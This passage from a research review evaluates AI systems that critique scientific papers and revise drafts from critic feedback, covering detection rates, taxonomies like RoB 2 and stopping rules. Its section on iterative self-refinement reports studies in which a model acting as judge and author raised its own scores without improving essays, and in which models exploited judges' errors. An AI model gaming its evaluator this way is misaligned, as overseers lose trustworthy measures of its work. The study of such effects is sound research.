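### A log of claims and doubts

Fang and colleagues tested their agent, ProReviewer (June 2026), on damaged reasoning. A single model, rather than separate modules, reads the paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. Each claim has a status, such as "to be verified", "supported" or "weak", which the agent can change when it finds new evidence. The agent uses the log to choose what to read next, and must cite log entries for every strength or weakness in its final review.

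This design suits checking a paper's research logic, because a claim in the introduction stays on the list until the agent has looked at the results. In the developers' example, the agent reads a claim of robustness "across domains", finds experiments in only one domain, and records the gap in the log.

The test used 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's papers, each in three damaged versions. A planted flaw counted as detected if a model judge found it among the weaknesses in the review.

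| System | Size of model (parameters) | Finding edits | Result edits | Conclusion edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 8 billion | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 397 billion | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 397 billion | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 8 billion | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 397 billion | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |

ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 comes almost entirely from edits to findings, the type that includes correlations reworded as causes. The log therefore seems to help with the flaws most like the one in the planning passage, but the agent still missed three quarters of them.

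The comparison with ReviewRL is the most useful for judging ProReviewer's design, because Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReviewRL with the same small model, training data, training stages and reward functions as ProReviewer. The ten-point difference is therefore probably due to the log and the step-by-step investigation.

TreeReview has a more elaborate structure but did worse. It breaks a review into a tree of questions, and an answer can lead to follow-up questions on the same branch. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the branches share no common record, so a finding on one branch can't inform the others. That could make reasoning errors harder to catch, since the claim and the evidence against it may come up under different questions. Its trees averaged 85 to 102 questions, depending on the paper's length. With the same small model, TreeReview used nearly five times as many tokens as ProReviewer.

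### Flaws that ProReviewer missed or left out

Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed flaws of each type. About half of the missed result edits were numerical inconsistencies that the agent never checked. It marked the text's claim of an improvement as supported without comparing it with the altered number in the table. A numerics module like Skepthical's might have caught some of these inconsistencies.

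Among edits to findings, reversed causal claims were the hardest to detect. If a paper shows that A causes B and the edit reverses this, both versions can look plausible on their own, so the critic has to work out from the experimental design which direction the evidence supports. Of the 50 missed edits to findings, 12 were reversals. The agent had mentioned three of these vaguely and the other nine not at all.

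The main problem with conclusion edits was that the agent logged the inconsistency but left it out of its review, which happened in 44% of missed cases. If the sample is representative, reporting every logged inconsistency would raise detection of conclusion edits from 27% to about 59% (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.44). A writing system could get some of this benefit by reading the log as well as the review, though the log would also contain more mistaken doubts.

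The detection rates are somewhat uncertain. In a check of 50 decisions, 88% of the detections the judge counted were correct, and the false ones included general requests to discuss how far the results apply. Fang and colleagues also don't report how often reviews of the undamaged papers would have matched the same flaws. None of the models tested was a frontier model, so a current frontier model might do much better with the same kind of log.

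### Filtering complaints through a rebuttal

Modules can also discard bad complaints. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes review questions specific to the paper and a separate reviewer agent answers each one. For a paper whose main contribution is a dataset, one question might be how the researchers controlled the data's quality.

An "author" agent then defends the paper against every complaint, using evidence from the text. The two agents argue for up to three rounds. The system discards any complaint whose combined score for validity and evidence falls below 0.4. The remaining complaints go to a ranking module, which gives more weight to the kinds of complaint that area chairs tend to repeat when they summarise reviews.

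About 40% of complaints remain after the author agent's rebuttal. For one paper on language models for antibodies, 12 reviewer agents made 36 complaints, and 14 remained. One discarded complaint was that the paper had not tried other training objectives. The author agent replied that the paper explained and tested its choice, and that leaving out some alternatives was not a design flaw.

Zou and colleagues measured how well the remaining complaints matched those that area chairs had judged valid in human reviews. Their F1 score, which is high only if the system both makes few unmatched complaints and covers many of the human ones, fell when they removed any part of the system:

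| Version of the system | F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 50.2 |
| Without the author's rebuttal | 45.2 |
| Without the ranking module | 48.5 |
| With 20 fixed questions written by experts | 48.6 |

The rebuttal made the largest difference, but a "valid" complaint is only one that the author agent judges to be well grounded in the paper. The agent does not judge whether the paper's scientific claims are true. In the planning example, it could reply that the difference is statistically significant and appears in all three programming languages. Both statements are correct, but the complaint survives only if the agents recognise that neither answers the objection.

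A rebuttal filter also can't find a flaw that every reviewer agent missed. It can only keep, refine or discard existing complaints, so its effect on detection depends on how many correct ones it discards. Zou and colleagues did not test this with planted flaws.

They also tested MARG, an older system that divides the paper itself into chunks and gives one to each agent. MARG scored 45.1 on the same measure, slightly below GPT-4o working alone (46.2). Dividing the text seems poorly suited to checking research logic, because the method, the results and the claim are often in different chunks, and an agent can notice a mismatch only if the others pass on the right details.

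### Five specialised sceptics

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system with five sceptic agents, each of which looks for one type of problem: scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility or fairness. The scope sceptic checks directly for over-claiming by comparing the breadth of a claim with what the paper under review tested.

Each sceptic makes a complaint and quotes supporting evidence. An advocate for the paper responds, and the sceptic revises or withdraws the complaint. A moderator then decides whether it is valid and whether to pursue up to two more specific versions of it. The sceptics work independently, so one sceptic's early complaint can't influence the others. At the end, a panel reviews the complaints and corrects their categories and severities.

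When reviewing an audio-synthesis paper, the scope sceptic objected to the abstract's claim of broad applicability because the experiments covered only single-voiced sounds. After the advocate replied that broader use was a future direction, the sceptic narrowed its objection to the claim of "high-fidelity generation", which the paper had tested only on those sounds.

The developers tested the system on 100 papers by comparing its complaints with weaknesses that human reviewers or later papers had pointed out and that the authors had not acknowledged. Coverage is the share of these weaknesses that the system's first ten complaints match, and precision is the share of its complaints that match one of these weaknesses. All the methods ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

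| Method | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| Without the panel review | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Five sceptics, no follow-up complaints or panel | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| One general sceptic with debate | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| One prompt covering all five categories | 32.6% | 22.5% |

The fall in coverage from 36.1% to 7.6% partly reflects the number of complaints, so it is weaker evidence for specialisation than it appears. In the procedure as printed, each sceptic can make an initial complaint and two follow-ups, so the general sceptic produces at most three complaints per paper, while five sceptics can produce 15. The papers averaged nearly six reference weaknesses each, so even if the general sceptic's three complaints each matched a different weakness, they would cover only about half of those in a typical paper.

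The single prompt is a better comparison because it allowed up to ten complaints. The complete system's main advantage over it was making fewer unmatched complaints, which raised precision by 17.8 points. Coverage of the known weaknesses rose by only 3.5 points.

All the methods also received at most 12,000 characters of each paper, or roughly 2,000 words. A sceptic might therefore report details as missing when the paper gives them later. The reproducibility sceptic, which looks for missing details, had the lowest match rate of the five, at 18.5%.

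The developers classified 50 weaknesses that no method found. Of these, 42% required knowledge from outside the paper, mostly from later work. Another 30% required combining information from three or more sections, for example to identify a confound, and 28% required subtle statistical reasoning. Specialised sceptics with debate did not solve the last two problems, which are the closest to weak scientific reasoning. This may be partly because the critics read only a short extract and couldn't connect it to sections they hadn't seen.

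### What agreement with human reviewers can show

The results for both systems depend on agreement with human-written complaints. A critic's comments are probably relevant if it often raises the same points as experts, and if it rarely does, it is missing problems that experts noticed. But a match doesn't establish that a complaint is correct, because human reviewers make mistakes. In the dataset that Zou and colleagues used, area chairs had marked 364 of 1,738 review segments (21%) as invalid.

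In Zou and colleagues' results, the measure barely separates valid complaints from invalid ones. GPT-4o had an F1 of 46.2 against the valid human complaints and 41.1 against the invalid ones. For DIAGPaper's match with the invalid complaints, they report only an adjusted score, which is the F1 divided by a measure of agreement with the valid ones. Undoing that division gives an F1 of about 40, almost the same as GPT-4o's. DIAGPaper's better adjusted score therefore comes mostly from matching more valid complaints, and there is little sign that it avoids invalid ones.

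An unmatched complaint may also be right. *Tree-of-Concerns* examined 100 of its system's unmatched complaints and judged only 13% to be factually wrong. It classed 40% as real weaknesses stated more specifically than in the reference list, and 27% as plausible weaknesses that nobody had recorded. The remaining 20% repeated limitations already acknowledged in the papers under review. The developers were judging their own system, so the true error rate may be higher.

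Measuring agreement with human reviewers can't show who is right when they and the system differ. For example, fairness accounted for 18.5% of the system's complaints but only 0.9% of the human ones. The developers suggest that human reviewers neglect fairness, but it could equally be that an agent whose only job is to find fairness problems will usually find one.

The choice of reference list and the details of the test also strongly affect the results. DIAGPaper scored best in its developers' tests, but in the *Tree-of-Concerns* comparison a reimplementation had a precision of 11.7%, below the 14.4% of a simple prompt. The reimplementation used 20 fixed questions and a single exchange with the author agent, and the reference list excluded weaknesses that a paper's authors had acknowledged. Neither ranking shows which system would catch more unsupported conclusions.

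Human reviewers may also miss subtle reasoning errors, which is the biggest problem with using their reviews to test whether critics can detect them. When they do, a critic gets the same score whether or not it catches the error. Planted flaws avoid this problem, so the smaller test of ProReviewer is better evidence about detecting weak reasoning than the larger comparisons with human reviews.

### Where specialisation helps, and what it costs

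The clearest benefit comes from giving a critic information it lacks, as with citation retrieval in astrophysics. Running code also helps with numbers and equations, although a general agent with good instructions can do that without a dedicated module. For reasoning, the best evidence is ProReviewer's advantage in detecting exaggerated findings, which came from tracking claims across the whole paper rather than from dividing the work among specialists.

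None of these four studies compares detection at equal cost. Skepthical cost $2.41 per astrophysics review, against an average of $0.55 for one model with the full instructions. Running all three models and combining their complaints would cost about $1.65. In machine learning, this would detect at least the 81.1% that GPT-5.5 found alone, which is more than Skepthical's 76.7%, but it would also combine the models' false complaints. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run an ensemble of equal cost.

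The five sceptics cost $2.40 per paper and the single prompt $0.08, a thirtyfold difference. The developers argue that the gains come from the architecture, since the single prompt also beat some methods that cost far more. That shows that higher spending doesn't guarantee better results, but not how well a cheaper method would do with the five sceptics' budget. Running one prompt thirty times might add little, given Litvak's results with repeated runs, but a mixture of prompts could do better. In the developers' analysis of overlap, their system, the single prompt and a simpler prompt together matched 40 reference weaknesses, while the best of the three alone matched 22.

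Fang and colleagues compared systems at roughly equal token counts by giving methods that use fewer tokens several attempts and keeping the best. ProReviewer still had the highest score, 0.57 against 0.50 for AgentReview with six attempts. But the score measured how good the reviews were, including how specific and useful, not whether they found the planted flaws. The systems' costs also differed, because ProReviewer's small model is much cheaper per token than the 397-billion-parameter model behind AgentReview.

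## Tests of risk taxonomies, checklists and grading instructions

A risk taxonomy is much easier to add than a set of critique modules, because it may need only a few extra lines in a critic's prompt. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Story2Proposal* that taxonomies have already improved the identification of "nuanced categories" in language-model output. They support this claim only by citing *AEGIS2.0*, the dataset of chatbot conversations.

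According to a note on the first page, the Story2Proposal system wrote most of the paper. The paper's reference list wrongly credits *AEGIS2.0* to an "Aegis AI Research Team", with the wrong year and a placeholder in the identifier.

### A taxonomy of harmful content

*AEGIS2.0* sorts harmful content into 12 core categories, such as violence and harassment, and nine narrower ones, such as malware and fraud. When a conversation fitted no core category, annotators marked it "Other" and could describe the hazard in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later turned these descriptions into the nine narrower categories.

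The dataset has 34,248 samples. At least three people labelled each conversation, and agreement was about 74%. If the labellers judged a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on whether the chatbot's reply was harmful, since the reply may have been a refusal.

Ghosh and colleagues then trained a small model to filter harmful content. Adding the nine narrower categories to its prompt raised its average F1 score on outside test data from 0.787 to 0.803. The score rose from 0.789 to 0.847 on one test set but fell from 0.789 to 0.759 on another. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the overall gain to phishing, malware and other risks that appear in the test data but not in the core list.

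So a longer list can help a filter notice harms that a shorter list omits. The comparison did not test a prompt without a list, and the longer list also made the prompt longer.

This probably carries over to scientific reasoning only in part. A critic may well overlook a kind of flaw that nobody mentioned, so naming it could help. But an unsupported causal claim can be worded exactly like a supported one, whereas a reader who knows what malware is can usually recognise a request for it from the request alone. "Writing a plan raises the agent's success rate by 27 points" would be a fair conclusion if plans had been assigned to runs at random. To judge it, the critic has to find out why some runs had a plan and others didn't, and the label "unsupported causal claim" contains no instructions for doing that.

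### RoB 2 and its signalling questions

Medical researchers have a tool that does explain it. RoB 2 is the 2019 version of the risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Reviewers use it to judge whether flaws in a randomised trial could have distorted a result. It has five domains:

- the randomisation process
- deviations from the intended treatment
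- missing outcome data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result

Each domain has *signalling questions*, narrow questions about what happened in the trial. In the first domain, for example, reviewers judge whether the order of allocation was random and whether it stayed concealed until participants had enrolled. An algorithm converts the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

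A trial is at low risk overall only if all five domains are. One high-risk domain makes the trial high risk. Ratings of "some concerns" in several domains can also make it high risk, but reviewers have to decide how many are enough. In a 2026 meta-analysis of a nerve block, *Efficacy of Ultrasound-Guided Pectointercostal Fascial Block Versus Control and Alternative Regional Techniques*, the reviewers set the threshold at three domains and judged trials with two case by case.

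### Language models applying RoB 2

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply the tool to 40 trials. Three trained reviewers rated the same trials and resolved their disagreements. The tool's second domain has two versions, one for the effect of being assigned a treatment and one for the effect of adhering to it, and each was used for 20 trials.

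The table shows how often the model's ratings agreed with the reviewers'. The last column, calculated from the reviewers' ratings, shows the agreement from giving every trial their most common rating.

| Domain | Model's own rating | Algorithm applied to the model's answers | Most common rating every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 85% | 85% | 55% |
| Deviations (assignment) | 65% | 68% | 55% |
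| Deviations (adherence) | 55% | 95% | 95% |
| Missing data | 84% | 84% | 70% |
| Measurement | 76% | 85% | 50% |
| Selective reporting | 94% | 94% | 55% |

The model often answered the signalling questions well but then gave a rating that didn't follow from its answers. Applying the algorithm to those answers fixed this. The gain in the measurement domain is more convincing than the larger gain for adherence, where the score rose from 55% to 95%. The reviewers rated 19 of the 20 trials as high risk for adherence, so a critic that called every trial high risk would also have scored 95%.

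A writing system could copy this arrangement, with a model answering narrow questions and ordinary software combining the answers, but it would still depend on the answers being right. In one case, the tested model quoted a sentence explaining that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's RAND function, then answered that there was no information about the method. It also miscounted participants, which led to wrong answers about missing data, and confused patient-reported outcomes with assessor-rated ones.

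Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*. In spring 2025 they tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 on 100 trials with published RoB 2 ratings. Agreement with the published overall ratings, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.06 to 0.13.

Trained human reviewers typically reach a kappa of just 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, so the models scored only slightly lower. Repeating the assessment with the same model gave a kappa of 0.34 to 0.52, so the models' ratings were more consistent with each other than with the published ratings, but still not reliable.

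All the models except Gemini also tended to be too strict. They flagged at least 94% of the trials that human reviewers had rated as high risk or of some concern, but only 31% to 38% of their high-risk ratings matched a human one. Gemini was too lenient and identified 5% of the high-risk trials. Some of the strictness arose because the models failed to retrieve protocols, even when told to. But when Nyrhi and colleagues replaced the models' ratings in the affected domain with the human ones, ChatGPT o3's overall agreement with the reviewers did not improve.

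Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the human ratings. Huang and colleagues' reviewers trained together for a week, while Nyrhi and colleagues took their ratings from six separate meta-analyses, whose authors may have applied the tool differently. Huang and colleagues also refined their prompt on six other trials until it gave satisfactory results.

Published ratings can even break the tool's rules. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) lists ratings of 50 trials by the original reviewers, a second human panel and ChatGPT o3. For one trial from 2012, the original reviewers broke the rules by rating one domain as high risk but the trial as low risk overall. The panel rated the trial as high risk overall, and the model rated it as low. Low agreement with such ratings doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned badly.

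### Eight kinds of error in machine-learning papers

RoB 2 covers only randomised trials. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader taxonomy for machine-learning papers and used it to plant errors in 220 papers from 2025 conferences. After quality checks, each paper still had about ten or more planted errors.

The detectors searched for errors directly, without writing a review. In "fast" mode, a model reads the whole paper once. In "deep" mode, a planning agent sets tasks for each section and specialist agents carry them out, using a shared summary of the whole paper. GPT-5 planted errors in one set of papers, and the table gives the share of them that GPT-5 then found.

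| Category | Typical error | Fast | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence manipulation | Invented or altered results | 69% | 78% |
| Method logic | A wrong derivation or unjustified assumption | 78% | 89% |
| Experiment protocol | An invalid baseline | 76% | 86% |
| Claim distortion | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence | 59% | 62% |
| Context misalignment | Methods and results that don't match | 65% | 76% |
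| Reference fabrication | A citation that doesn't support the claim | 65% | 93% |
| Ethical omission | Undisclosed risks or computing resources | 61% | 89% |
| Rhetoric bias | Exaggerated novelty | 45% | 64% |

The planning passage would fall under claim distortion, the category where the elaborate procedure helped least. Detection of claim distortion improved more in two other pairings of a model that planted errors and a model that looked for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 49% to 62% on the distortions planted by GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 30% to 45% on those planted by o4-mini. In all three pairings, though, detection improved less for claim distortion than for errors overall.

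GPT-5 was also better at finding errors it had planted itself. In a fast-mode test on another set of papers, it found 72% of them, but only 37% to 65% of the errors that seven other models had planted. The deep mode also scored low in the astrophysics tests by Zubeldia and colleagues.

Tu and colleagues then gave the error reports to an AI reviewer, and describe its reviews as stricter and more discriminative. The scores support "stricter" better than "more discriminative". With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reviewer, the average overall score of undamaged papers dropped from 8.20 to 6.81, but the gap between undamaged papers and those with GPT-5's errors grew only from 0.42 to 0.50 points. With GPT-5 as the reviewer, the gap shrank from 0.64 to 0.48. A feedback loop that compares two drafts by score would gain little from the error reports, although the written comments may be more useful.

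### A workflow of 45 steps

Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024), in *STRICTA*, interviewed two experienced biomedical researchers about how they assess a paper and turned the answers into a workflow of 45 connected steps. The reader reads passages or extracts information from them in some steps, and draws conclusions from earlier answers in others, such as whether the results are plausible. More than 40 researchers and students then used the workflow on 22 papers.

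People who followed the same steps agreed only moderately on the yes-or-no questions, at 0.42. Dycke and colleagues also fitted a causal model to the answers to estimate how much each step affected the final verdict. Whether the conclusions fully answered the research questions had the largest effect, at 0.37, but clear and concise writing also had an effect of 0.20. Readers therefore seem to have given papers extra credit for their prose, even after working through every step.

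The researchers also gave language models the paper and a person's final verdict, and asked them to reconstruct the steps in between. GPT-4o scored 0.72 on the yes-or-no decisions, while people scored 0.80 when compared with each other. GPT-4o scored 0.88 when it was given the person's answers to the preceding steps. A version without the workflow graph scored 0.83.

These conditions are not fully comparable, because the test with human answers left out the steps about figures and tables. But the results fit Dycke and colleagues' explanation that early mistakes spread through the workflow. A long chain of questions could therefore do worse than a short one, at least with models of that generation. The scores measure agreement with human answers, and the papers contained no planted flaws.

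### Evaluators trained to follow criteria

Models can also learn to apply criteria better. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that contained explicit criteria, a scoring scale and an example of each score. The first stage of training rewarded correct scores. In the second stage, the model reread the criteria and reconsidered its score, and it received the largest reward for correcting a wrong score.

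The small model's average accuracy on four tasks rose from 0.67 to 0.76, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.74) and o3-mini (0.75), which did not have this training. But most of the gain came from tasks included in the training, such as rating how useful a peer review is, where accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

The gains were smaller on two new tasks. Accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.78 for judging revisions, and from 0.71 to 0.74 for deciding whether two summaries agreed about a paper's novelty. The summaries agreed in 56 of the 76 pairs, so a model that always answered "agree" would also have scored 0.74.

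None of the four tasks involved deciding whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results. The untrained models also received the criteria, so the experiment measures the benefit of training, not of having criteria.

Tu and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, more directly for this problem, using planted errors labelled with their eight categories. After training, the model found 57% of the errors, up from 41%, and 63% of its complaints matched a planted error, up from 39%. But the same process produced the training and test errors, so the model may partly have learned what planted errors look like.

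### Attention, labels and tests

A taxonomy can direct a critic's attention, standardise the names of flaws, and supply a test for each flaw, but it doesn't always do all three.

The evidence that directing a critic's attention helps is fairly good. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 16 to 22 points with Zubeldia and colleagues' concise prompt.

Standard labels mostly help the people and software that use the critic's output, because a critic can only label a flaw it has already noticed. Tu and colleagues used them to report claim distortion separately, and Litvak built a taxonomy of errors in psychology papers, partly from the INSPECT-SR checklist, before planting any errors. A system like Story2Proposal could also use labels to send problems with causal claims to the writer and missing captions to the renderer.

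Tests matter most when a critic assesses reasoning, because they give it something specific to check. RoB 2's signalling questions do this, as did Zhang and Li's grounding prompt, which had judges check an answer against the agent's own analysis. Dycke and Gurevych's guided prompts, which drew on a conference's general reviewing guidelines, did not outperform generic ones, perhaps because such guidelines give a critic little to check.

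### A short checklist for the planning passage

Here is an invented checklist of four questions, applied to the passage about planning:

| Question | Answer for the passage | Problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the numbers match each other? | 115 of 160 is 72%, and 108 of 240 is 45% | No |
| Is the difference too large to be chance? | p < 0.001 | No |
| If the text claims a cause, what determined which cases received it? | The agent chose when to plan | Yes |
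| Did the study examine every situation that the claim covers? | No run had a compulsory plan | Yes |

The third question exposes the main flaw, and the critic can answer it from the second sentence of the passage. The fourth exposes the problem with the advice to developers. A vaguer question, such as "Do the results support the conclusion?", would be easier to get wrong, because a critic could answer yes and cite the p-value.

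If the study had used only 20 tasks, with 20 runs of each, and had randomly assigned planning to eight of the tasks, the agent would have planned in all 160 runs of those eight and in none of the 240 runs of the other twelve. Asking the third question would no longer reveal a problem, because chance would have determined which tasks got a plan.

But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the study would in effect compare eight tasks with twelve, not 160 independent runs with 240. If some tasks are much harder than others, a 27-point difference could easily be luck. None of the four questions covers this flaw, and the answer to the second would be falsely reassuring because the p-value assumes independent runs.

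A fifth question about independence would cover this flaw but not others that nobody had anticipated. The "Other" category in *AEGIS2.0* suggests a partial remedy, which is to end the list with an open question such as "How else could these results have come about?" This is harder to answer than the narrow questions, but it also applies to unanticipated flaws.

### Separating the taxonomy from the longer prompt

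None of these experiments tests how a taxonomy affects the detection of poor inference while holding the model and the length of the instructions fixed. Ghosh and colleagues studied harmful content and changed the list and the prompt length together. Zubeldia and colleagues' prompts also differed in length, and their benchmark left out interpretive judgement. Huang and colleagues had no condition without RoB 2, and Tu and colleagues compared models and reading procedures.

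A direct test would give one model three prompts of equal length: general advice on careful reviewing, a list of named flaws, and the same flaws written as questions. The model would review each paper with and without planted flaws, only half of which would be on the list. Its reviews of the papers without planted flaws would show whether the list merely makes it harsher, as may have happened with RoB 2, and the unlisted flaws would show whether looking for some problems makes it miss others.

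## Experiments in which a critic's feedback drives revision

Detecting a flaw doesn't by itself improve the paper. In a feedback loop, the flaw goes away only if five steps succeed:

1. **Notice:** the critic recognises the flaw.
2. **Report:** the critic describes it in output that the rest of the system can use.
3. **Accept:** the system decides to act on the complaint.
4. **Repair:** the writer removes the flaw everywhere it appears.
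5. **Recheck:** the system confirms the repair and looks for damage from the edit.

If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, only 33% of flaws complete all five steps. Detection rates measure the first two steps at most. Fang and colleagues' agent sometimes failed at the second step, when it logged an inconsistency but left it out of the review. Story2Proposal's printed procedure is weak at the fourth step because it doesn't return the criticized section to its writer.

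*RefineBench* (2025) tests whether models can find mistakes separately from whether they can fix them. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields and scores answers against checklists. Most models improved little over five rounds when they had to find their own mistakes, but improved considerably when they received feedback. Reasoning models kept fixing only the aspects they had dealt with at the start. Finding mistakes therefore seems harder than fixing them, at least for these models, though a critic's feedback helps revision only if it is correct.

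The feedback also has to be specific. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), vague feedback often stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, while feedback on a particular aspect of the output reliably changed that aspect. For the invented passage about planning, the comment "strengthen the analysis" could produce another paragraph about Table 2. The comment "The agent chose when to plan, so remove the causal claim here and in the introduction" is much harder to misread.

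### Two stopping rules

*FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge et al., 2026) describes a system that writes and revises grant proposals. A self-review agent rates the draft out of 10, based on logical coherence, compliance, scientific merit and feasibility, and writes instructions for fixing it. The system applies the fixes and repeats the review until the score reaches 8 or it hits the round limit, which is three in "balanced" mode and eight in "beast" mode.

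A score of 8 means that one model, in a single reading, rated the draft as good overall. The logic may still be unsound, because the score also covers three other qualities. A draft that runs out of rounds leaves the loop without passing. After the last review, another agent polishes the language.

Repeated reviews also give a weak draft more chances to score well by luck. Suppose a draft deserves a 7, the revisions don't change its quality, and the critic's scoring errors are independent with a standard deviation of one point. The draft would have a 16% chance of reaching 8 in a single review, a 40% chance within three reviews, and a 75% chance within eight.

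Liu and colleagues tested their system without the self-review on ten research topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the proposals on a 78-point rubric. The scores dropped moderately, mainly for internal consistency and writing standards. This is some evidence that the self-review loop fixes errors, but a proposal can earn many of the rubric's points by having the right parts. When the researchers removed the subsection that lists a proposal's innovations, the score for the applicant's research record fell to 27.8% even though the record hadn't changed, because the rubric requires explicit links between past papers and listed innovations.

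*NVAITC AI Scientist* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA system for biomedical research whose rule looks stricter. In the part that reviews research proposals, one model performs a task, such as summarising the proposal, and an evaluator model checks the output. The output passes if the evaluator rates it sufficient with enough confidence. The loop ends after a set number of consecutive passes. A failure resets the count to zero and sends the evaluator's criticisms back to the first model. If the loop reaches a maximum number of attempts, it reports failure.

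The printed algorithm generates a new output before every check, so two passes in a row belong to two different outputs, and the system returns the second after checking it only once. Consecutive passes can show that the first model has become fairly reliable at satisfying the evaluator, but not that the final text survived repeated scrutiny.

The developers report these figures for 18 production runs:

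| Stage | Average attempts | Passed first time | Average issues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 4.7 | 5 of 18 | 14.2 |
| Reviewer | 1.7 | 12 of 18 | 0.8 |
| Proposal rewriter | 9.5 | 0 of 18 | 32.3 |

An average of 1.7 attempts means that some reviewer runs finished after one attempt, so that stage can't always have required two passes.

The evaluators flagged 852 issues. Omitted or unspecific content made up 48.6%, and new content that the rewriter added without marking it made up 25.4%. Hallucination or fabrication accounted for 3.2% and factual contradictions for 0.6%. No category covers conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, so a faithful summary of a badly reasoned proposal should pass. The total is also a poor measure of how many flaws the loop removed, because several attempts may contain the same omission and the developers report no check of whether the flags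 were correct.

In the system's main case study, people caught the most important error. The agent had defined high blood pressure by laboratory readings, while the experts used diagnosis codes and prescriptions. Comparing the two sets of labels revealed 3,950 people whom only the agent counted as cases. The team then had the agent change the definition and rerun the analysis.

### Essays that satisfied only the critic

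*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest demonstration that revising text with a critic's feedback can raise the critic's score without improving the text, though the models it used are now several generations old. The experiment began with 23 college application essays written by people. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

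Both roles used a rubric covering conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The researchers also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. This gave four settings and 92 chains of essays per model.

Twenty-three human annotators with a background in the humanities scored the essays with the same rubric. Three annotators rated each essay, and none saw two versions from the same chain. An "offline" judge, the same model without the conversation history, also scored each essay separately.

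With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from the judge's role in the loop and not just from using a model as a judge.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores seemed to depend most on whether the judge and author saw the same history. The gap was obvious when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, it was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and author gradually come to misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model.

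Of the four rubric items, only conventions kept improving in both the judge's and the humans' scores. Human scores for the other three levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds. The loop was good at fixing grammar and punctuation, which are the closest thing in an essay to a structural requirement.

GPT-4 did better. The scores it gave were still inflated, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. The experiment didn't test using different models as judge and author, and application essays contain no research logic that revision could damage. The experiment is good evidence that a critic's rising score can mislead, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with current models or scientific papers.

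The offline judge agreed with people when its scores had no influence on the revisions, which suggests that having a fresh copy of the critic score the final draft is a simple precaution. But if a loop started choosing revisions by those scores, it could end up exploiting the fresh critic's mistakes as well, as the theory of optimising against a score predicts.

### Later evidence for and against repeated revision

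Several later experiments test parts of Pan and colleagues' design, though none repeats it exactly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how people and models did on a second attempt at the same three tasks. People improved on all three, by 17.8% on a film-rating task and by 6.0% and 4.7% on two sets of questions with objective answers. No model improved consistently, and on film ratings every model got worse, by between 5.1% and 29.2%. Further tests with the GPT-5 series showed the same overall pattern.

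DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.6% on one set of questions, but its first attempt was already 94.8% accurate, so it had little room to improve. The tasks also involved no separate critic, so they test whether a model can reconsider its answer rather than whether it can use good feedback.

A separate critic can help, at least by rejecting bad revisions. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept rewriting its answers without a judge became wordier, and its ninth answer beat its sixth only 40% of the time. Adding a judge improved the results. This supports rules that keep or reject each revision, like the one in PaperOrchestra, though the experiment measured which answer won a comparison, not whether its reasoning was correct.

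Using a different company's model as the critic may not stop a model from exploiting the critic's errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the judging errors that models learned to exploit carried over to other model families.

### Feedback on related-work sections

Related-work sections are a useful test for a feedback loop because some of their faults are concrete. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) had models write this section for 44 language-processing papers, which cited 644 others. An evaluation system turned its findings into written feedback, and each model produced five drafts.

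A valid section had to cite every paper supplied, invent none, describe each paper consistently with its abstract and introduction, and state how the new paper relates to earlier work. Other criteria, such as the section's length and the space given to each paper, followed the original authors' preferences.

Describing the cited papers consistently was the hardest requirement. The main tests used GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Of these, o3-mini produced the best first drafts, but only 20% of them had no inconsistent citations, compared with 10% for Llama 3.3. With feedback, o3-mini failed more often and the other three didn't improve.

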